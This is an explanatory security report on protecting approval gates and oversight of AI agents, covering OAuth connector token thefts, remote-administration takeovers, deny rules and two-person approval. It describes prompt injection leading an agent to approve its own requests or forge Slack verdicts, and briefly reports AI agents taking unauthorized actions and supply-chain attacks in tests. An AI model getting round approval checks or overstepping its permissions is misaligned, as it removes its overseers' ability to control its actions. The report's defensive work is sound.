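| Reason for the change | The agent, marked as unverified |
| Time when the request expires | Its own clock |

The server's name serves the same purpose as verification of payee in bank transfers. If planted text on a web page leads the agent to propose an attacker's address, the phone displays "unknown server" because the address isn't on the company's list. The approver can see that something is wrong without remembering any numbers. The agent must not be able to change the list, or it could add the attacker's server and defeat the check.

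To satisfy the third condition, the request appears in an app on the approver's enrolled phone, where the agent can't draw on the screen or press the button. Weng considers this kind of separate channel the strongest option and a terminal shared with the agent the weakest. For this purpose, approving by phone from the train can be safer than approving on the laptop, if the phone app is better protected than a chat account.

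When the approver taps "allow", the phone computes a hash of the details on its screen and signs it. The gate checks the signature and compares the signed hash with the hash of the change it is holding. If the relay server had replaced an attacker's address with the correct one on the way to the phone, the approver would approve the correct address, but the hashes wouldn't match and the gate would refuse to run the attacker's change.

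A malicious update to the phone app itself is still possible, and it is the closest equivalent to what happened at Bybit. The app could display one change and sign another, and every check at the gate would succeed. To discover this, the approver needs a second source of information, such as an ordinary DNS lookup from a different device after the change. Bybit couldn't reverse its transfer, but the web shop can restore its old DNS record in about a minute. Other computers may keep using the wrong address until their stored copy expires, so the company should shorten that storage time a day or two before the move.

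## Connectors and the access they give

The web shop makes so few DNS changes that a prompt for each one is practical. An agent that answers the shop's support mail may open hundreds of messages a day, and nobody wants to approve each one. So the employee sets up a connector, which lets the agent work in the mailbox under permissions the employee grants once.

Most connectors use OAuth, a standard that gives an application access to an account without giving it the password. For the support mailbox, the process has four steps:

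1. The agent's application sends the employee's browser to the mail provider with a list of the permissions it wants. OAuth calls these scopes. One scope might cover reading mail and another sending it.
2. The employee signs in at the mail provider, which displays a consent screen with the application's name and the scopes.
3. If the employee agrees, the provider sends the browser back to the application with a short-lived code.
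4. The application exchanges the code for an access token and usually a refresh token.

The application attaches the access token, normally a bearer token, to every later request. Access tokens often expire within about an hour. The application then uses the refresh token, which may work for months, to get a new access token without involving the employee.

A program on the laptop can store the tokens there, while a cloud service keeps them on its own servers, often with the tokens of all its other customers.

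### What one consent covers

A consent screen describes a category of access, such as "read and send email", so the employee can't see any of the messages the agent will later send. The consent isn't tied to a particular action and may remain in force long after the employee has forgotten it. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec*, an article by the software vendor Permit.io, points out that OAuth delegates access, but something else has to decide whether each action should run.

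The gate can make that decision. According to PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications*, each tool in a connector can be set in Claude to always be allowed, require approval or be blocked. The shop could let the agent read mail and write drafts freely but require approval before it sends anything. However, the gate only holds calls that come from the agent. Someone who copies the access token can send requests directly to the mail provider without triggering an approval prompt.

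Connectors also change after people approve them. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked connectors for six weeks and found new tools, wider permissions and new abilities to write data. One change every nine minutes adds up to

6 × 7 × 24 × 60 / 9 = 6,720

changes over the period. PromptArmor sells a service that tracks such changes, and the average covers many connectors, so any one of them changes much less often. Still, a new tool may fit within a scope that the employee granted long ago, in which case OAuth doesn't require a new consent screen.

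### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chat agent owned by Salesloft, a sales software company. Many businesses had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. In August 2025, thieves used those connections to copy the records.

In a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, Salesloft traced the theft to its account on GitHub, a service for storing source code. An intruder had access to the account from March to June, downloaded code and added a guest user. The intruder later got into Drift's Amazon Web Services environment and took OAuth tokens belonging to Drift's customers. CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft hadn't explained how the intruder got into either system or why the tokens were stored there. *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), by the security firm SpecterOps, offers a partial explanation, saying that Salesloft kept deployment secrets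 in GitHub, so a break-in there also exposed the Amazon environment.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google's account of what happened next. From 8 August until at least 18 August, the thieves exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems, including support cases, customer accounts, user details and sales opportunities. Google thinks they mainly wanted credentials. They searched the stolen data for passwords, Amazon access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support cases are a likely place to find these because customers sometimes paste passwords into them. The thieves deleted their query jobs, but the logs survived.

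On 9 August, the attackers used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in what Google calls a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Only accounts connected to Drift were exposed.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. According to a September report in The Hacker News (2025), 22 companies had confirmed an impact. The true number is probably in between, since some of the 700 may have lost nothing and some victims may not have come forward.

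On 20 August, 12 days after the first known theft, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Google revoked the email tokens and disabled the integration only after confirming the tokens' misuse on 28 August. It also told Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. The connection between Salesforce and Salesloft resumed on 7 September, according to SecurityWeek.

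Google found no vulnerability in the core Salesforce platform. The requests carried valid tokens for an application that Salesforce's customers had approved, so Salesforce answered them. As SpecterOps put it, those customers had "extended their trust boundary outward into Salesloft's cloud", though most had probably never thought of it that way.

### Two more token thefts in 2026

Klue sells software for tracking competitors, and the software connects to many of the same services as Drift. According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary*, an attacker used a stolen GitHub token on 11 June 2026 to add code to the company's integration service. The code collected customers' access and refresh tokens. CRN's *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* reports that Huntress, an affected customer, found that the attacker got in with a credential Klue had created for a prototype.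 Klue had abandoned the prototype, but the credential still worked.

More than a dozen organizations confirmed that they were affected, according to a *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms. Several were security companies, including Huntress and BeyondTrust, so their expertise evidently did not protect them from a supplier's mistake.

CRN also cites the security firm ReliaQuest, which found that scripts copied Salesforce records over roughly 24 hours. At one point they made nearly 1,000 queries in 15 minutes, more than one per second. No approver could have reviewed requests at that rate, and none was asked to, because each query ran under consent the customer had given earlier.

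Salesforce noticed the suspicious activity and told Klue on 12 June. Klue shut down the affected service and replaced the OAuth credentials the same morning. The defenders responded much faster than in the Drift case, but the theft had taken only a day.

The other case involved Context.ai, which offered consumers a workspace where AI agents could act in their other applications. In March 2026, the company stopped an intrusion into its Amazon environment, which it then closed. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) says the company learned in April that the intruder had probably also taken OAuth tokens and had used one to get into the Google Workspace of Vercel, a web hosting company. Vercel wasn't a Context.ai customer, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

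Vercel says that the attacker took over the employee's Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached company systems. The attacker decrypted some environment variables (settings that programs read when they run), but only ones that Vercel classed as non-sensitive.

Shutting down Context.ai's servers couldn't cancel tokens the intruder had already copied. Such tokens work until they expire or someone revokes them at the service that accepts them.

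### The confused deputy

An attacker can misuse a token without stealing it by getting the trusted program that holds it to use it on the attacker's behalf. A program tricked in this way is called a confused deputy. Prompt injection does this to agents, but the same problem can also occur between servers with no AI model involved.

Suppose an MCP server connects many agents to the shop's mail provider. The provider treats the server as one application, whichever agent is using it. After the employee consents once, the provider may save the decision and skip the consent screen next time. If the MCP server doesn't check whether the employee approved each new client, an attacker's client could use the earlier consent to get into the mailbox.

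Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires such servers to get the user's consent separately for each client. The server must record which clients each user has approved and check that record before it contacts the mail provider. Its consent page must name the client, list the permissions and show the address that will receive the tokens. That address must exactly match the one the client registered. Otherwise, the employee could approve a familiar name while the access went to someone else.

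The specification's July 2026 revision, which according to WorkOS (2026) was still current in September, also limits where a token can be used. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) sets two rules:

- A client must name the server for which it wants a token, and each server must reject tokens issued for another. A token for the shop's calendar server is then useless at its mail server.
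- A server must not pass a client's token on to the service behind it. It has to use a separate token issued for that service.

Without the second rule, a client could use its token directly at the mail provider and bypass any limits or checks in the MCP server. The request might also appear under the wrong program in the mail provider's logs, which would make a theft harder to investigate.

*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) presents the revision as a response to earlier confused-deputy failures. Naming the recipient has been mandatory since June 2025, but WorkOS says this step is still widely omitted. The protection works only if the server that issues the tokens also supports it.

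None of these rules would have stopped the Drift thieves. They used Salesforce tokens at Salesforce, the intended recipient, and the customers had consented to Drift's access.

### When a connector can answer approval requests

Suppose the shop's gate sends its approval requests to a Slack channel, much like the chat relays for Telegram. Later the approver connects the agent to Slack so it can post progress reports. Many connectors act as the person who set them up, so the agent's posts may appear under the approver's name. If they do, and the relay checks only the sender, it will accept a "yes" written by the agent. Text planted in a support email might make the agent write that "yes".

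Read-only access to an email account that receives approval messages could give an agent control of the oversight channel. If an approval message contains a link that works for whoever opens it, the agent can approve its own request. The same account may also receive login codes and password-reset messages.

None of the three thefts is known to have involved a forged approval. But FINRA lists Slack among the services whose tokens the Klue attacker stole. It does not say whether those tokens allowed posting, so a company that answered its agent's requests in Slack would have had to consider that the attacker could forge an approval. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* describes a flaw in OpenAI's Workspace Agents that could let an agent act under an employee's identity without the usual approvals.

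The agent should therefore hold no credential that lets it write a verdict. Approval is meant to protect against an agent that is mistaken or under someone else's influence, and it can't do that if the agent can approve its own actions. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the list of approvers or the rules about which actions need approval, since it could then bypass approval without forging a verdict.

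The cheapest remedy is to give the agent its own Slack account and mailbox, under its own name, and have the gate refuse verdicts sent from them. A one-person business can easily neglect this, because the owner uses the same login for everything and a second account may cost a monthly fee. The connector should also have no access to the place where verdicts arrive.

If the approver's enrolled phone signs each verdict, the gate can ignore whatever anyone types in Slack, and the agent can safely post in the channel.

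### What would have limited the Drift theft

Stolen tokens and self-approving agents need different defenses:

| Defense | Against the Drift theft | Against an agent that approves its own requests |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scopes | Less data to steal | Effective if they exclude the approval channel |
| Short lifetimes | Little help, because refresh tokens leaked too | None |
| Tokens tied to a key | Strong if the thieves couldn't copy the key | None, because the agent's program can use the key |
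| Separate identities | Clearer logs | Strong |
| Central revocation | Ended the theft | Limits later damage |

Narrow scopes would have made the tokens less valuable. A website's chat agent may need names and contact details, but it probably doesn't need every old support case. Model Context Protocol guidance recommends starting with low-risk permissions and requesting more when an operation needs them. But it also lets a client request every scope the server lists if the server hasn't specified which ones it needs, so people will probably keep seeing consent screens that list too many permissions.

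Short access token lifetimes would have given limited protection. A one-hour access token in use on 8 August would have expired long before Salesforce cut off Drift on 20 August, but a thief with a refresh token could have kept getting new ones. Model Context Protocol rules require rotation for public clients, such as phone apps, that can't keep a secret of their own. With rotation, the service replaces the refresh token each time the client uses it, and can detect a theft if the thief and the real application both try to use the same one. Drift's integrations ran on servers, which can usually keep a secret, so the requirement would probably not have covered them.

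DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), a 2023 OAuth extension, protects bearer tokens against theft by tying them to a key. The application creates a key pair, and the service that issues the token ties it to the public key. With every request, the application signs a short statement containing the request's type and web address, the time and a unique number. A thief who has only the token can't produce that signature. The signature doesn't cover the contents of the request, so DPoP can't replace binding a verdict to an exact action. The July 2026 MCP security rules don't require DPoP.

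Whether DPoP would have stopped the Drift intruder would have depended on where Salesloft kept the private keys. If they had been in the same storage as the tokens, the intruder could have taken both. If they had been in hardware that signs without releasing the keys, the intruder would have had to make each request through Drift's own systems. That would have given Salesloft a better chance to notice the intruder and a way to stop the requests. The Klue attacker ran code inside the integration service and might have been able to get signatures there, but only until Klue shut the service down. Salesforce would also have had to support DPoP.

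Salesforce might have achieved much of the same protection with a simpler restriction, accepting Drift's tokens only from Drift's known servers. Larsen and colleagues published 20 network addresses linked to the campaign, and 18 belonged to exit points of Tor, a network that hides where its users are. The restriction would have blocked requests from those 18 addresses. It is probably the best option where a service doesn't support DPoP, although the vendor has to keep its list of addresses up to date.

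Giving each integration its own identity wouldn't have prevented the theft, but it makes one easier to investigate. Google told affected companies to look for unusual activity by the "Drift connection user" in their Salesforce logs. If an integration acts under an employee's ordinary account, investigators have to work out which actions were the employee's.

Revocation ended the theft, and earlier revocation would have limited the damage further. It also has to cover every connected service, as the eight-day gap between the Salesforce and email responses shows. MCP's Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension became stable on 18 June 2026. According to SlashID, it moves consent from the individual user to the company's identity provider. An administrator could then refuse a grant like "Allow All" for the whole company. Access tokens already issued may keep working until they expire, so short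 lifetimes are still useful alongside central control.

The web shop may have no identity provider, but its mail and chat services usually list the applications connected to each account. The owner can review those lists every few months and remove any applications nobody uses. The owner would also benefit from practicing revoking the agent's access before a theft happens, including from a phone, because the warning may arrive when they are away from a computer.

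## What happened when remote administration servers were taken over

An attacker who takes over a remote administration server can install software, run commands and erase disks on every computer it manages, whereas a stolen connector token exposes data from only one service. Several such server takeovers are well documented.

Many of the victims had not chosen the tool that attackers used against them. Small businesses often pay a managed service provider (MSP), an outside company that manages its clients' computers, and the MSP chooses the software. The web shop could easily be such a client.

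### Kaseya VSA, July 2021

Managed service providers (MSPs) use Kaseya's VSA to install updates and fix problems on their clients' machines. In 2021, some used VSA servers that Kaseya hosted, and others ran the server on their own premises.

On Friday 2 July, the ransomware group REvil took control of servers that customers ran themselves. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment to unlock them. According to the company's incident report, quoted in TechTarget's *Kaseya*, the attackers got past the login through flaws in VSA and then used its standard functions to distribute the ransomware. The managed computers received an instruction from their usual server and carried it out. Kaseya found no sign that anyone had altered its code, so this attack didn't need a poisoned update like the one that carried SUNBURST.

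Kaseya (2021) counted about 50 breached customers out of more than 35,000, and 800 to 1,500 affected businesses among those customers' clients. The share of its own customers was therefore about

50 / 35,000 ≈ 0.14%

Chief executive Fred Voccola told customers in a video that it was "less than 0.01%", which is too low by a factor of about 14. Either figure makes the attack look small. But for judging a control plane, it is more useful to know how far the damage spread from each breached customer:

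800 / 50 = 16 and 1,500 / 50 = 30

On average, then, each one exposed between 16 and 30 other businesses.

The attackers claimed far more on their website, "more than a million systems", according to Kroll's *Addressing the Ransomware Attack Against Kaseya VSA Customers* (2021). Spread over 1,500 businesses, that would be about 670 computers each, yet Kaseya describes many of the businesses its customers serve as dentists' offices, accounting firms and restaurants with fewer than 30 employees. Some victims were larger. WatchGuard's *MSPs* mentions the Swedish supermarket chain Coop, which had to interrupt business, and 11 schools in New Zealand. The claim still looks inflated. The attackers had good reason to exaggerate because they were asking for $70 million to unlock everything, though Kaseya also had good reason to keep its own count low.

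Kaseya had known about part of the problem for almost three months. DIVD, a Dutch group that finds security flaws and reports them privately, told the company about seven flaws in early April. Breedijk (2021) says in *Kaseya VSA Limited Disclosure* that the attackers used one of the seven. The flaw Kroll identified matches one that Kaseya had fixed on its hosted servers on 26 June. Customers who ran their own servers were still waiting for that fix when the attack came six days later, and all the breached customers ran their own servers.

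Breedijk doesn't blame Kaseya and calls its response "on point and timely". Since even a cooperative vendor can fail to fix a flaw before attackers exploit it, anyone choosing an approval product has reason to ask how soon fixes reach the servers that the vendor doesn't run.

The first warnings reached Kaseya at about 2 pm on 2 July, and it shut down its hosted service within an hour. It could not remotely shut down servers on customers' premises, so it could only ask the owners to turn them off, and for some the message came too late. DIVD scanned the internet for VSA servers that were still running and alerted the network owners.

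The shutdown also left MSPs that hadn't been attacked without their console for nine days. Kaseya first expected to restore the hosted servers on 6 July but didn't begin until 11 July, when it also released the patch for customers' own servers. In *Kaseya Ransomware Attack*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA told the MSPs' clients to install updates by hand in the meantime and keep backups disconnected from the network. It also advised them to limit an MSP's accounts to the systems the MSP manages and to disable those accounts when nobody is using them. Disabling an agent's remote access when nobody is using it would be just as useful, since a session that is off can't receive a forged command.

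### BeyondTrust and the US Treasury, December 2024

BeyondTrust's Remote Support lets a technician work on a distant computer. In the hosted version, customers' own instances run in BeyondTrust's cloud. In December 2024, an intruder got into several of these instances with one stolen key.

The key was an API key, a credential that programs use to identify themselves to each other, and it belonged to BeyondTrust's own infrastructure. According to WA SOC's *BeyondTrust Discloses Data Breach Details* (2025), a notice from the government of Western Australia, the key could be used to reset local passwords on customers' instances. A strong password therefore gave a customer little protection, because someone else could replace it. There seems to have been no rule requiring the customer's consent before a vendor credential could change who was able to log in.

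Customers could not have prevented the theft of the API key either. *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach Exposed 17 SaaS Customers via Compromised API Key* (Lakshmanan, 2025) reports that the intruder first used a previously unknown flaw in another company's application to reach part of BeyondTrust's Amazon cloud account.

BeyondTrust found 17 affected customers. *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach Exposed 17 SaaS Customers via Compromised API Key*, a news summary from HEAL Security, lists the US Treasury as one of them, mentions no other affected federal agency, and links the breach to Silk Typhoon, a hacking group based in China. The total is far below Kaseya's 1,500, but it counts the Treasury as one customer however many computers its technicians can reach, and it doesn't measure how valuable those computers were to a spy.

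Cybersecurity Dive reported that BeyondTrust noticed odd behavior on one customer's instance on 2 December and established three days later that others were involved. According to CRN's *BeyondTrust Discloses Compromise Of Remote Support Software*, the company revoked the key, informed the customers it knew about and suspended their instances the same day. Once the key was revoked, the intruder could no longer use it anywhere. Three days is much shorter than the 12 that passed before Salesforce cut off Drift, but it is still a long time for an intruder to have a technician's view of a government computer.

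During the investigation, BeyondTrust found and patched two flaws in its remote access products. Its advisories didn't describe either flaw as under attack, but CISA added one to its catalog of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Customers who read only the advisories would have had less reason to patch quickly.

### SimpleHelp, 2025

A serious flaw in SimpleHelp's remote administration software became public in January 2025. A patch followed soon afterwards, but many organizations hadn't applied it by June, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Warns Hackers Are Exploiting SimpleHelp RMM Vulnerability in Ransomware Attacks* (2025). CISA added the flaw to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities on 13 February and issued a full advisory four months later because ransomware groups were still getting in through old versions.

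CISA's advisory *Ransomware Actors Exploit Unpatched SimpleHelp Remote Monitoring and Management* (2025) describes an attack on customers of a company that makes billing software for utilities. The attackers probably got in through unpatched copies of SimpleHelp. They disrupted the customers' services and pressured them by locking their data and threatening to publish it. CISA doesn't say how many victims there were.

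Some of CISA's advice is for vendors that bundle SimpleHelp with their own products. A utility that bought billing software may not know that it includes a remote administration tool, and so may not patch it. CISA tells these vendors to take an outdated server offline or stop it, upgrade it immediately and contact their customers. It tells customers to upgrade even if they find no trace of an intruder, and to make daily backups on a drive that they disconnect afterwards. It also suggests that vendors publish a list of the components in each product. Such a list would also be useful for agents, where a chat plugin or relay can arrive as part of a larger package.

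Sophos' *DragonForce actors target SimpleHelp vulnerabilities to attack MSP, customers* describes a similar attack on an MSP. The attackers took over the MSP's SimpleHelp server, and Sophos, a security company, has "medium confidence" that they used the flaws from January to do it. They collected the names and settings of clients' devices, along with their users and network connections. They also stole data and sent ransomware to the clients' machines through the MSP's own console. The console gave them both information about each client's systems and access to those systems. An agent's control plane can do the same if it stores transcripts of every session.

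One client escaped the attack because the Sophos protection on its computers and the Sophos team monitoring them together blocked the ransomware and cut off the attackers' access. The MSP and its clients without that service lost data and had files encrypted. Sophos sells the service, so it had a commercial reason to publicize this result, and one client is a small sample. But the explanation makes sense, because the protection checked what a program did on the computer even when the instruction to run it came from the MSP's console.

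### Stryker and Microsoft Intune, March 2026

Microsoft Intune is a cloud service for managing a company's computers and phones. An administrator can use it to install applications, run scripts, change settings and wipe devices, such as lost laptops. On 11 March 2026, attackers reportedly used Intune to wipe devices across Stryker, a large US maker of medical equipment.

Two Stryker filings with the US securities regulator disclose less about the attack, mentioning neither Intune nor wiped devices. The *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed on the day of the attack, describes a global disruption to the company's Microsoft environment. The *Form 8-K* (2026) from the next day adds that the disruption extended to order processing, manufacturing and shipping.

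The estimates of how many devices the attackers wiped come from sources other than Stryker. The law firm Alston & Bird cites public reports of "thousands". The training organization SANS refers to a "fleet-wide wipe", which could mean almost any number, and ThaiCERT's *Stryker Hit by Cyberattack via Microsoft Systems* mentions only a large number of devices. None of them identifies who counted the devices, but "thousands" is probably safe as a rough estimate.

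ThaiCERT, citing preliminary analysis, says the attackers took over administrator accounts and created new ones with the highest privileges. If so, resetting the stolen passwords wouldn't have been enough to lock the attackers out. Alston & Bird reports that the press attributed the attack to Handala, a pro-Iranian group linked to Iran's intelligence ministry.

Stryker said on the first day that it had no indication of ransomware or malware, but the 23 March entry in its *Customer Updates* (2026) says investigators found a malicious file that the intruder had used to run commands and hide. The file could not spread. The intruder therefore used more than a legitimate console, but nobody has reported that the wiping depended on infecting each device. Reports point to an ordinary Intune function as the means of wiping, and CISA, whose alert Microsoft and Stryker helped to write, describes the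 danger as misuse of legitimate management software.

The damage was limited because Stryker ran its products separately from its office systems. Its hospital beds and defibrillators kept working, as did the communication services it hosts with Amazon and Google. Unit 42, which helped with the investigation, found no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' or suppliers' systems. But late shipments of personalized implants forced hospitals to reschedule some operations planned for the week of 16 March, and Stryker was still restoring systems a week after that.

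Stryker also wrote that its teams had worked to "regain access", which suggests it had lost control of some of its own systems. A company in that position may be unable to use its console to stop the attack.

The official response came within a week. On 14 March, Microsoft published advice on securing Intune, and four days later CISA (2026) urged all US organizations to follow it. CISA wants companies to give each administrator only the permissions the job requires and to protect those accounts with phishing-resistant logins. It also recommends Intune's Multi Admin Approval, which requires a second administrator to approve actions such as a wipe. CISA says the principles apply to other management software too. They would apply unchanged to a console that manages AI agents.

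### Four entry points

| Case | Entry point | Reported reach | Whose count | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaseya VSA, 2021 | Flaw in the server | About 50 customers and 800 to 1,500 of their clients | Kaseya | Quick shutdown |
| BeyondTrust, 2024 | Stolen vendor key | 17 customers | BeyondTrust | Revoking the key and suspending instances |
| SimpleHelp, 2025 | Unpatched installation | Several clients of one MSP, no overall total | Sophos | Separate protection on one client's computers |
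| Stryker, 2026 | Misused administrator accounts | "Thousands" of devices | Public reports cited by Alston & Bird | Products kept apart from office systems |

Patching would have protected the SimpleHelp victims. Kaseya's victims had no patch to install, and no one has reported a patchable flaw in Intune in the Stryker case. Stronger logins might have kept the intruder out of Stryker's administrator accounts, but they would not have helped Kaseya's customers, because the attackers bypassed the login on their servers. BeyondTrust's customers depended on the vendor to protect its own key. A company that defends against only one of these problems, usually the one most recently in the news, remains exposed to the other three.

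The cases don't settle whether it is safer to run the server oneself. Kaseya's hosted customers got the fix earlier, and their vendor could switch everything off for them. That supports using the hosted relays of Anthropic and OpenAI, at least for a small shop that would be slow to patch its own server. At BeyondTrust, though, the hosted service was the one the intruder reached, because the vendor held a key that worked on many customers' instances. The web shop can't inspect how Anthropic stores its keys, but it can find out whether a vendor credential alone is enough to approve an action. The best evidence that it isn't enough is a verdict signed on the approver's phone.

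Old flaws are becoming more dangerous to leave unpatched. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September. None of the exploited weaknesses were new, but attackers now work faster and more cheaply. They may soon have much better tools. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could break into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help, succeeding in all 12 attempts. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the model's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching and a setup error gave it a head start. Taking four months to install a patch was already risky in 2025, and it would be unwise for a company to plan on having that long now.

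### Where the comparison with AI agents holds

For AI agents, the closest match to a remote administration server is a console that sets the rules for many agents. Suppose a company has 200 developers, each with a coding agent, and one administrator account controls which actions need approval. An intruder with that account could remove the approval requirement for all 200 agents at once. The approval gates would apply the new rules, just as the computers at Stryker accepted a wipe command from Intune.

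For an approver with a single laptop, the more relevant precedent is BeyondTrust, where one vendor key gave access to many separate customers.

The harm could also last longer. A good backup can restore a wiped laptop, but it can't undo the theft of mail or customer records that an agent can reach. CISA's advice to keep offline backups is still sound, but it protects against less of the harm.

The old cases may apply directly to the web shop. If an MSP manages the employee's laptop with a tool like VSA, whoever takes over the MSP's console controls the computer on which both the agent and its gate run. The intruder then does not need to forge a verdict, and enrolled phones and signatures are of little use, because the intruder controls the program that checks them.

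The shop can reduce this risk without replacing its MSP. CISA recommends asking outside vendors which security controls protect their remote administration tools. The owner could ask who can log in to the console, whether those logins resist phishing and how quickly the MSP installs patches. The shop could also move the gate and the DNS provider's password to a separate service that the MSP doesn't manage. The laptop could then only request a DNS change, so an intruder who controlled it would still need the approver's approval.

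### Where an agent is different

The computers in these four cases carried out the commands the console sent. With an AI agent, a new task goes first to a language model, which may refuse it. A model might well refuse to encrypt every file on a company's laptops, for example. The four cases don't show how often that would happen, because none of them involved a language model.

Relying on the model to refuse harmful commands would be a mistake, partly because many commands never reach it. A change to the gate's rules, for example, goes straight to the gate. The harmful commands that the model does read often look like normal work. Administrators wipe laptops whenever employees leave, and the wipes at Stryker were harmful because of who ordered them, which the model can't tell from the text of the command. Anthropic's auto mode has a related limit, because if a thief is writing the user's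 messages, the classifier compares the agent's actions with what the thief wants.

An attacker can also make an agent misbehave without taking over its console, by planting text for it to read (prompt injection). The damage usually starts smaller, because the text affects only the agents that read it, whereas a console command can reach all of them.

AI agents can also cause harm without an attacker. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations during a routine cybersecurity test. It also found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which target a victim through its suppliers, more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

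Kaseya's emergency measure would be harder to copy for AI agents. When Kaseya turned off its hosted servers, the managed computers stopped receiving remote instructions, and their owners could keep using them. An agent that loses its control plane can keep doing whatever its rules allow in advance, unless it is set to pause when it loses contact. A vendor that shut down a compromised relay would also block the stop commands that users send from their phones.

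## Controls that still work when the channel is compromised

An attacker who has taken over the approver's account or the company's administrator console can send commands that the laptop accepts as genuine, so checking the sender again won't help. The remaining protection comes from limits that nobody can lift remotely and from other people whose accounts are still secure.

### Limits that a remote command can't lift

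The simplest limit is a rule that blocks an action without asking anyone, which Claude Code calls a deny rule. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that require a prompt, then rules that allow. The first match decides, so a narrow allow rule can't create an exception to a broad deny rule. If the web shop has a deny rule for the agent's DNS tool, a thief with the approver's phone never gets a prompt to approve its use.

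Auto mode gives weaker protection. Its classifier blocks DNS changes by default, but it may lift a block if a user message names the action and its details, and an attacker who controls the approver's account can write that message. An instruction such as "don't touch DNS" is even less reliable, because the classifier rereads it from the conversation at each check and Claude Code can drop it when shortening a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a guarantee.

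Deny rules have gaps too. A rule that names a whole tool takes it away from the agent, but a rule for one shell command matches only the command's text and can miss the same program when the command is written differently. Anthropic's sandbox is a firmer control because the operating system restricts which files and network addresses commands can reach. On a computer with no central policy and no company login, a "mod", Anthropic's name for a kind of installed extension, can also approve a call that a deny rule refuses, so the owner should install only trusted mods.

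Some settings work in only one direction. A shared project can turn off automatic connection to Remote Control but can't turn it on, and Anthropic follows the same principle elsewhere:

- Deny rules in a project's settings file apply at once, while its allow rules wait until someone trusts the folder.
- A project's settings file can't start a session in auto mode or in the mode that skips permission checks.
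- Any settings file can turn off the tool that publishes pages on claude.ai, and no other file can turn it back on.

An attacker who slips a settings file into the project can therefore inconvenience users by tightening the agent's limits, but has much less scope to loosen them.

Other decisions require a person at the machine. The dialogs for trusting a project or accepting a new MCP server never go to the phone. Claude Code also won't skip permission checks in a session that started without that option, so a thief who takes over such a session can't switch them off from a phone. The phone can change some other settings, which the owner can list in the Claude app to see what a thief could alter.

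An administrator's console is harder to guard against, because its purpose is to change the rules on many machines. Claude Code asks the person at the laptop before it applies certain centrally delivered settings, including those that run shell commands, reroute traffic or weaken the sandbox, and it exits if the person refuses. But Anthropic's list of these settings doesn't include permission rules, and Claude Code can't show the dialog in non-interactive runs. Anthropic describes centrally delivered settings as "a client-side control, not a security boundary".

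A company can also install a policy file on each computer, which employees can't change without administrator rights. But according to Anthropic's ranking of policy sources, Claude Code by default ignores most of that file when Anthropic's servers supply a policy. Someone who takes over the console may therefore be able to override the local rules, so any limit that has to survive a takeover should be enforced outside Claude Code.

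Anthropic's guide to secure deployment suggests using a proxy, a separate program outside the agent's environment that holds the credentials and adds them to the agent's requests. The agent never receives the DNS provider's password, and the proxy can block requests to destinations that aren't on its list. However, an ordinary proxy can't read encrypted traffic, so it can identify which provider the agent is contacting but not which record the agent is trying to change.

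For the web shop, it would be simpler to keep the password and the list of permitted servers in a small service that only changes DNS records. If the console doesn't manage the machine where this service runs, an attacker who controls the console, the relay and the phone could point the shop at the wrong one of its own servers, but not at one the attacker runs.

### Requiring a second person

A company can't forbid every dangerous action, since it may need, for instance, to wipe a stolen laptop remotely. Two-person approval keeps such actions available but requires a second authorized person to agree.

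Microsoft's version for Intune is Multi Admin Approval, which CISA recommended after the Stryker attack in March 2026. The day before CISA's alert, *Best Practices* (2026) from Health-ISAC, a group in which health organizations share security information, called for a second approver by default on all destructive Intune commands.

Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* lists what a company can protect in this way:

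- wiping, retiring or deleting a device
- deploying apps, and scripts for Windows computers
- compliance and configuration policies
- device categories
- administrator roles
- the approval policies themselves

An administrator who wants to make a protected change in Intune submits it with a written justification. A member of the approver group for that type of change accepts or rejects it. If it is accepted, the requester must return and select "Complete" before Intune makes the change. Nobody can approve their own request, even if they hold the Global Administrator role, one of the most powerful in a Microsoft environment.

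The rule also covers programs. When a program tries to change something protected, Intune holds the change and returns a code. After a person approves the request, the program submits the change again with that code. Programs can't approve requests, and exempting one from the rule takes two administrators. An AI agent that managed laptops under its own program identity could therefore request a wipe but not approve one. If the agent worked through an administrator's browser session, Intune might attribute its actions to that administrator, which is another reason to give agents their own accounts.

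### Who appoints the second approver?

An intruder with one sufficiently privileged account might appoint an accomplice as the second approver, or create a new account for that role. According to ThaiCERT, the Stryker attackers created new administrator accounts.

Role changes should require two people as well. Intune can enforce this, and Microsoft (2026) tells companies to begin with role changes and device wipes. The approval policies need the same protection, because an intruder who could delete them could then act without an approver.

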